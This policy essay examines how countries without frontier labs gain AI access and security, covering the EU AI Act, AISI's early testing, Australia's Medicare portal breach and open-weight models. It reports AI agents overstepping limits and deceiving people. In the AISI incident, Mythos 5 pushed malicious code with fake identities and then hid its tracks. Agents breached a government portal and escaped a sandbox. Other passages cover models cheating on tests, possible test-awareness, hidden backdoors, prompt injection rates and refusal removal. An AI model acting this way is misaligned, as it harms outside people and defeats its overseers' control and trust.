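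France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral AI was founded in Paris that spring. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser and shareholder, and he campaigned against the Parliament's version. In Germany, Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of about 500 million dollars that November. Large German companies backed it, and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, publicly praised it. Aleph Alpha's chief executive argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

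They got part of what they wanted. The final Act sets some basic requirements for all developers of general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy, and adds heavier duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That threshold was above anything Mistral was known to have trained at the time. The Act also exempts many open-weight models from some of the paperwork, which suited Mistral because it was then giving its models away. In February 2024, after the governments had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Several members of the European Parliament complained that the case for European independence had ended up helping an American company.

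Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably influenced their governments, but that influence can't be the whole explanation. Italy took the same position without a comparable company, and American developers were also lobbying for lighter rules. Later events in Europe also fit this explanation less well. Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest models in 2024. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined a call for a two-year pause in applying the Act, but the Commission kept 2 August as the date for the duties on general-purpose models, and Mistral signed the accompanying code of practice.

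The United States offers a stronger test because its companies are at the frontier. Trump backed out of signing the order in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The theory predicts this leniency, and the September accord also fits it. But three weeks after that remark, his commerce secretary forced the withdrawal of what Anthropic considered its best models. The FTC has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opposes new regulation partly because he suspects that large companies want it as a "moat" against competitors. That reason for wanting few rules has little to do with favouring national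 champions.

The administration has thus been lenient in its general rules and harsh towards individual companies. It could be harsh because Americans could still use OpenAI's and Google's models, as well as Anthropic's older ones, when Fable was switched off. If the French government withdrew Mistral's best model, it would be acting against the country's only prominent developer of large models, which it has for years presented as the answer to dependence on the United States. Most countries that hope to train a frontier model could afford at most one such company, so they would be in France's position.

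## Early access and warning for countries without a frontier laboratory

A government that can delay a model can also study it before the public gets it. Other governments have to ask for this early access, which they want most for cyber security. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, so it matters who has it first. If a power company gets the model two months before criminals do, it can search its own software and repair what it finds. If both get it on the same day, the company has to find and fix every flaw before the criminals find one they can use.

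The head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model, possibly from another developer. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many other companies would have models in the class of Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In that time, defenders must check that a reported flaw is real, tell the people who maintain the software, wait for a patch and install it on every affected machine. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Such averages depend heavily on which flaws are counted, but a fall of that size would leave defenders little time to patch a flaw after it becomes known.

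### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could look for flaws in important software. The launch partners listed on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all American. The other organisations, more than 40 in number, build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

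Other countries lost less from this choice of partners than the list suggests. Italian hospitals and Kenyan banks also run software from Microsoft and Apple, and when those companies fix a flaw, the hospitals and banks get the patch along with everyone else. They need staff who install updates promptly, but they don't need Mythos. Microsoft will not, however, look for flaws in software that a country has written for itself, such as the program that calculates Italian pensions. To check that software with the model, the country's own people need early access, or they have to wait until everyone has it.

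On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A water company in a small country would rank low by that measure, even if the country depended on it.

The expansion continued after the American order of June ended, but in the first days of July the European Commission still had no access to Mythos. According to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing and said that the Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for broader involvement, saying that trusted partners should be part of the process when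 Washington controls such technologies, so that both sides apply similar standards.

A second supplier helps, as the Commission found when it was able to work with OpenAI's model while waiting for Anthropic's. But the US government has authority over both companies, so having two suppliers offers little protection against an order that covers both.

Access narrowed again on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The company told British officials that no organisation outside the United States had the model, although it had written in June that it intended future expansions to include organisations overseas.

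### How Britain lost and regained early access

The British government set up AISI in 2023. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. According to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024. It later examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misbehaviour, and it published an evaluation of Mythos Preview about a week after Anthropic announced the model. HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype* describes that evaluation as independent public support for some of Anthropic's claims. Such support helps explain why a company would cooperate, since outsiders have less reason to doubt a government that has tested a model than a developer that calls its own product dangerously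 capable.

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, although Anthropic gave access to similar American bodies. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, was calmer. He wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, that AISI still spoke to Anthropic daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

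On 24 September, the exclusion began to look less like one company's choice. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The White House therefore wanted the same head start that other governments were seeking.

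The official also called this the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished first. Under such a policy, British testers could still start before the public, but only if the Americans finished their review well before the launch.

The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week proposing a leading role for AISI in international AI safety. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

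The White House then changed its position. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the reversal, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

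In an exchange carried by NDTV Profit, Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last. He said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems justified, because the White House had restricted access through a request and restored it by dropping that request, and it could make the same request for the next model.

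Narayan concluded that Britain needs to develop more technology itself to have a greater say over AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. This would protect early access only if British companies could make a model good enough to replace the American ones. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) considers the same choice for the whole continent and concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models, because a European frontier project would be extremely expensive. But October's reversal shows that an ordinary understanding between governments is far from a guarantee.

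Early testing is also only part of what a country needs. AISI can tell ministers what a new model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but to find flaws in the tax system's code, somebody has to run a capable model on it. Britain has started to do this. In the same speech, NDTV Profit reports, Narayan described two pilot projects in which officials had used frontier models to find over 1,000 possible flaws and were trying to get such flaws patched faster. He also announced a task force to protect government systems. Some of the 1,000 will probably turn out to be harmless, but the pilots are the most direct British evidence that access to a strong model helps a government defend itself.

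### What AISI's testing changes at the developers

Early access could also give Britain influence over how developers make their models safe. The best case for judging this is a test that went wrong in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* says the team was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to complete a task, such as finding a protected piece of data. The team ran seven models 122 times in total. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers against hacking, which it may do as a trusted tester but ordinary customers cannot.

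In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

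The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI could not establish when the agent had recognised that its targets were real, or how far it had treated them as part of a fictional test. The agent had no instruction to deceive people and none to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, the prompt also wrongly implied that the task had no solution within its intended limits. AISI concluded that this error did not fully explain the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

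AISI also made mistakes. It kept internet access open after models had become capable enough to misuse it, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its security staff noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and thought AISI was right to disclose what had happened. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to the iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

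At first Anthropic treated the incident mainly as a problem of testing. In a statement on 4 August, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by 31 August Anthropic was analysing the incident in depth, together with three cases from its own tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic also promised to examine AISI's transcripts for what they revealed about the model's behaviour. It published the result in October as *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and by then it was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

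AISI's testing thus led a foreign company to study and publicly criticise its own model. Any effect on how Anthropic trains its models is harder to show, because Anthropic had disclosed its own three cases on 30 July, five days before AISI published, and so already had reasons to act. AISI later reran the scenario and reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less often. Their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so the drop in attacks may partly reflect the test itself.

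This is weak influence compared with Lutnick's order, because AISI could only publish its findings and wait. Four weeks after publishing them, it lost access to the next Mythos model. Anthropic excluded all foreign organisations, so there is no sign that it was retaliating, but AISI could not compel it to grant access.

In publishing its findings, though, AISI has recently been more useful to other countries than its American counterpart, CAISI. A government with neither a laboratory nor a testing body depends on what others publish. AISI publicly reported Mythos 5's conduct within about a week of discovering it. In June, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while officials put Trump's new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI still published a joint assessment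 of a Chinese model with AISI in July.

Britain has this role because it hired and funded skilled testers early. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading companies' models. Skill in testing seems to explain Britain's influence better than owning a laboratory would, since a country could own a modest national model and have none of this expertise. Britain's influence still depends on developers' cooperation and, as has been visible since September, on the US government's tolerance.

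### The breach of the Medicare portal

A pre-release test is of little use against a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. This happened to Australia in June 2026, after OpenAI gave an unreleased agent a research task about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent ran inside the company without a public model's usual safeguards. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then it turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

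A flaw in the portal let anyone send instructions to the server through its public reporting page without logging in. The agent used the flaw to read parts of internal program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

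The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the sequence of events from them.

| Date in Canberra | Event | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs | OpenAI |
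| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Security staff find the email in their daily check | Services Australia's security team |
| 14 September | The team starts to verify the flaw and alerts technology executives | Part of the agency's management |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | The national cyber security authorities |
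| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | The centre of government |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach in New York | The public |

The breach took place on 18 June American time, the date many reports give. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the time from breach to notification at 84 days. OpenAI did not know about the breach for about 54 of those days. It then waited about 30 days before telling anyone in Australia, and it sent the notice to an inbox that outside researchers use to report bugs. According to Head Topics, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the government formally learned of the breach. It is not established whether Altman knew about it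 by then.

Someone could have noticed the AI agents' activity sooner. The Paypers' *Australia probes OpenAI over AI agent health site breach* reports that Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found public records of agents targeting the Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. OpenAI did not say whether those attempts were connected to the Medicare breach, but it acknowledged that its models had reached other Australian services. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* lists among them a Victorian health reporting system, where agents found an exposed access key, and a database of past fires run by the parks service of New South Wales. OpenAI admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's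 *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

A frontier laboratory in Sydney would not have prevented any of this, because an American company's agent could still have reached the portal over the internet. OpenAI did not know about the breach until August, so even the American government, with its authority over the company, could not have learned of it from OpenAI in June. After August, Australia needed a law that required OpenAI to report the breach. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches.

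On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. They include mandatory reporting of misbehaving AI and cyber incidents, and the government will also create a regulator that can test models independently and impose large penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. Australia can apply such rules to companies that want Australian customers, as Italy did with its privacy law, but reports will still be late if a company is slow to notice what its own agent has done.

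### The case for basic security first

Many security specialists think governments overrate early access. They believe most attackers exploit ordinary weaknesses, so a country gains more from competent staff, prompt updates and rehearsed plans than from a few weeks' early use of a new model. Woodward and Rogoyski, who want dependent states to secure access, accept much of this. They write that basic failings still cause most successful intrusions, and that the danger from losing access therefore lies mainly in the future.

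Woodward and Rogoyski's main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers deceived Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive testing, and the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The tools were mostly open-source and unsophisticated, and the agent sometimes invented results that people then had to check. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI attacks so far have exploited familiar gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, on a larger scale.

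The NCSC's evidence from March 2026 can support either side. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. But no public model finished the attack, and their activity was fairly easy to detect, so an organisation that monitored its network had a good chance of catching them. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, argued in April that AI would at first expose organisations that had neglected basic security.

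Part of that reassurance is already out of date. By July, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, were completing a 32-step attack on a weakly defended simulated company network in six or seven of every ten attempts. Mythos Preview had also found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Basic security measures cannot remove a flaw that nobody knows about, because no patch exists. The NCSC doesn't regard these measures as enough, and it wants defenders to adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do.

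There is some evidence that finding flaws early helps defenders. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, and the developers patched it before anyone exploited it. IBM has found that organisations which use AI and automation extensively in their security save more than two million dollars per breach on average. That comparison probably overstates the effect of AI, since organisations that can afford such tools also tend to have better security staff. Neither result required access to a model before its public release, so both are stronger evidence for using AI in defence than for getting early access to it.

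AISI's own incident partly supports the sceptics. A careful maintainer stopped the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. Neither needed a frontier model to do this. AISI later advised businesses to get the basics right and be cautious with code from outsiders, though it added that in several cases the attack had come close to succeeding.

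The value of a head start depends on how quickly a country can use it. Anthropic wrote in June that models could find so many flaws that verifying and patching them had become the bottleneck. A government without the people to do this work would get little more than a long list of weaknesses. Australia's review recommended that agencies disconnect systems that don't need to be online and clarify who must report an incident to whom. Neither step requires access to a model. Services Australia took five days to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had described to it in an email. At that speed, a warning one week before a model's release would have left two days for repairs.

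## Open-weight models as a substitute for training

A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it, while early access to a closed model lasts only as long as the developer and its government allow. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them from China, were a few months behind the frontier. If these models can do most of what a domestically trained frontier model would do, the case for training one is much weaker.

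### What a country gets with the weights

The weights are files, so once a ministry has stored them on its own machines, no foreign company or government can switch the model off or replace it with a new version. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable within hours of the American order of 12 June, but an office running Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers would have been unaffected.

The user of an open-weight model also decides what it may work on. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of what OpenAI thought was an isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that distributes open-weight models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but Fable's safeguards did not recognise the work as defensive. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and contained the attack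 "very quickly", its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but the incident shows how a developer's general rule can hinder a defender.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other benefits: no data goes back to the developer, users pay only for computing power, and researchers can do some kinds of safety work that require the weights. For instance, they can watch how the network responds internally or test it thousands of times without asking permission.

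Developers of open-weight models usually don't release the training data or the details of post-training. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that open weights therefore shift the opacity from the supplier to the model, which may still contain biases and hidden back doors. No known method of inspecting the weights can rule out a back door, so a defence ministry would have to take some of the model's behaviour on trust.

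Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes only half a byte, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. Licences vary too. DeepSeek released its V4 models under the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence can restrict what a law-abiding government or its contractors do with a model, though it can't disable the model.

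### Changing a model's values

Downloading a model removes some of the developer's influence, because the download doesn't include the filters and standing instructions of the developer's own chatbot. The remaining influence is in the weights, which a country can change by fine-tuning.

Teams that adapt a model to a country usually continue its pre-training on a large body of local text, then do instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good answers. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation, makes either step much cheaper. It leaves each large table of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the team trains only 256,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many.

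Taiwan's government began adapting open-weight models in 2023 with the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, or TAIDE, at a cost of $7.4 million. Chavez reports that the team started with Meta's Llama 2, later moved to Llama 3, and trained the models further on traditional Chinese and English text, including material from Taiwanese government and media sources. One aim was to give people an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which must follow the "core socialist values". The adapted models still carry some American influence, which Taiwan presumably found more acceptable.

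Singapore gave its SEA-LION project about $52 million to cover 11 South-East Asian languages. The team trained the first models, which had 3 to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 980 billion tokens. GPT-4 was much better overall, though SEA-LION was better at recognising the emotional tone of text in the region's languages. For the second version, the team adapted Llama 3 instead, and the result generally beat other open models in those languages. The third version was based on Google's Gemma 2. In late 2025 the team released a version based on Qwen, which Alibaba had trained on 119 languages and dialects.

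SEA-LION has been built on three foreign models in about two years. This gives the project some real independence, because the texts and examples its Singaporean team collected work with any of them. But the team, which once worried about "West Coast American bias", now also has to check for Beijing's influence.

Some of that influence survives in the weights. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 without the filters of DeepSeek's own service. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of cases when the request contained nothing politically sensitive, and in 27 per cent when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had necessarily intended this, and suggested it might be a side effect of training the model to be hostile to certain political topics. The Manhattan Institute's *An American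 Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that several Chinese models write more or less secure code depending on who the user is. A team adapting such a model to Thai or Malay would have little reason to test for this.

Developers can remove political censorship from open-weight models. The American search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. It had experts identify about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, collected some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity reported that the new version, R1 1776, answered freely and reasoned as well as before. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing reported a similar success later that year, but had tested its version on only about 25 sensitive questions.

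These results don't rule out remaining traces of the original training. Perplexity knew which topics to look for, but nobody has a comparable list for subtler matters, such as which historical figures a model describes warmly. Ordinary cultural adaptation may leave those largely unchanged. The Thai and Nordic versions of Llama that Chae and colleagues tested suggest this, since further training had weakened their refusals but barely changed their knowledge of the local culture.

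The fine-tuning data can also bring in foreign values. Collecting thousands of examples from citizens is slow, so many teams ask an existing AI model to write answers as if it were, say, a Korean pensioner. Yao and colleagues warn that such data reflect how the generating model portrays the community and may repeat that model's stereotypes. A ministry that used GPT or DeepSeek to produce its examples could end up training its national model on an American or Chinese model's portrayal of the country's citizens.

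An open-weight model gives a country considerable control over the model's values. The country can fix the errors and omissions it knows about without anyone's approval, for a few million dollars. It has much less control over attitudes the model learned in pre-training, but a government that trained its own model on the same internet text would have much of the same problem.

### Safety practice after the download

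An open-weight model comes with its developer's safety decisions, including which dangerous material to leave out of the training data, which requests to refuse and how thoroughly to test. A country that downloads the model can change its own copy but has no say over the next version. Because the weights are free, the country can't pressure the developer by threatening to stop paying, as a customer could.

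Kimi K3 illustrates this lack of influence. AISI and CAISI, two of the world's most expert testing bodies, reported in July 2026 that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive operations. Their report came four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Moonshot released them anyway, and there is no sign that the report changed its plans.

Safeguards on open-weight models are also easy to remove. As AISI explains, the monitoring, filters and bans that protect a closed model don't work on copies that other people run. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, which users who have the weights can often reverse. AISI met few obstacles when it tested recent open models. A government can put its own filters and monitoring around the copy that its civil servants use, but neither it nor China, the United States or the developer can do this for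 a copy in a criminal's hands.

Weak safeguards also put the model's legitimate users at risk. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker of such risks that the American safety company Gray Swan launched in late 2026. One of its tests hides malicious instructions in material a model has to read, such as a web page. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. A tax office that let the Nvidia model read taxpayers' letters would take a large risk unless it added defences.

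Some closed models also did badly, so openness does not fully explain the results. On a test of whether models cheat to get a good score, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The developer's effort and priorities evidently matter too. But a developer can strengthen a weak closed model for every user overnight, whereas someone has to strengthen each copy of an open model separately.

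A country does get full authority over how it deploys the model. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this more important than people usually assume, because much of the near-term danger comes from giving capable models too much freedom and too little supervision. Moonshot warns in its release notes that K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. Any competent organisation can isolate a system, restrict its permissions and log what it does, even if it did not train the model.

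### Cyber defence and the gap to the frontier

How much open models help a country prepare depends on how good they are and when the country gets them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3's hacking ability with that of the best closed models.

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models. K3 did not reach the final stage, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, on any of the tasks. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

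The testers also had K3 try a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the strongest closed models. On average, K3 got to step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so K3's one success doesn't mean it could break into a well-run bank. UK AISI and CAISI had also switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full capability, which a paying customer can't do. And K3 took only a small selection of the tests. These limitations don't easily explain its result on exploits, though. K3, the best open model of July, never succeeded at this stage, which matters most to an attacker,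 while the best closed models succeeded about half the time.

Other researchers express the gap in time, by asking how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one.

| Measured by | Open model | What it was tested on | Time behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | general ability | about 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks | 4 months |
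| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated networks | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | hacking, combined index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | general ability | 177 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general ability | 93 days |

The CAISI figure is from ORF Middle East, and the Epoch AI figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last two figures are the newest. Raschka (2026) calculated them on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323.

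For general work, the best open model is about three months behind the best closed one. Over the past two years, the major open releases that Raschka lists came out two to six months after the closed models they matched, and the gap has not clearly narrowed or widened. The gap seems larger in hacking, at about half a year. AISI measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it may have narrowed somewhat, but the tests differ too much to be sure.

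Three months can still mean a big difference in ability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on another Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. All these figures compare only published models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the American government and its chosen partners may already be using those models.

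A country can accept such a gap for many purposes. ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open models are already good enough for most business work and far cheaper. They also cost less in AISI's security tests, where an attempt on the simulated network that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, Italy could have an open model check its pension software repeatedly, even if a frontier model would find more in one pass.

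*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance wrote with the Carnegie Endowment, says that governments often haven't worked out which of their needs a "good enough" model can meet and which require a frontier model. Defence against an attacker who has the best model is the obvious candidate for a need that requires a frontier model.

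Open weights are least useful as a source of warning. AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as a head start for defenders who have the best closed ones. A country that has only open models gets no head start, because it receives each new model on the same day as criminals do, and it may take longer to put the model to use. Its experts can study the weights thoroughly, but only once everyone else has them too.

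### Whether new models will keep coming

Nobody can recall the weights that a country has already stored, but they quickly become outdated. To stay only a few months behind the frontier, the country needs developers to keep releasing better ones. Chatham House, the London think tank, considers relying on foreign open models "significantly better" for middle powers than relying on foreign proprietary ones, but adds that this can still be a form of dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to use open models as a hedge, and they find the hedge both more capable and "more politically exposed" than people commonly assume. The US government, the Chinese government or the companies themselves could stop the release of new models.

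The launch of Kimi K3 set off a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. On 21 July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could impose sanctions if Chinese companies had stolen American technology. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

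American companies objected within days. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration on 22 July, arguing that restricting access to foreign models would weaken them and give the largest AI companies a monopoly. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights in general. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories conceded that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace modified versions, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition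 Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

Many signatories of the letter had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out access to Chinese models. OpenAI signed late, and the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. These interests don't make the letter's arguments wrong, but the coalition could shift if its members' interests changed.

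An American ban on Chinese models would not affect a copy stored on a server in Jakarta, but it could hurt the many users abroad who reach these models through American cloud companies. ORF Middle East also expects the United States to put pressure on countries that build Chinese models into important systems, as it did over Huawei's telephone networks.

The most important American measure so far is a licensing rule for advanced chips. Chinese developers have rented much of their computing power from data centres in other Asian countries. Since 19 November, data centres have needed an American licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.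 The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which may make it harder for those countries to run large open models.

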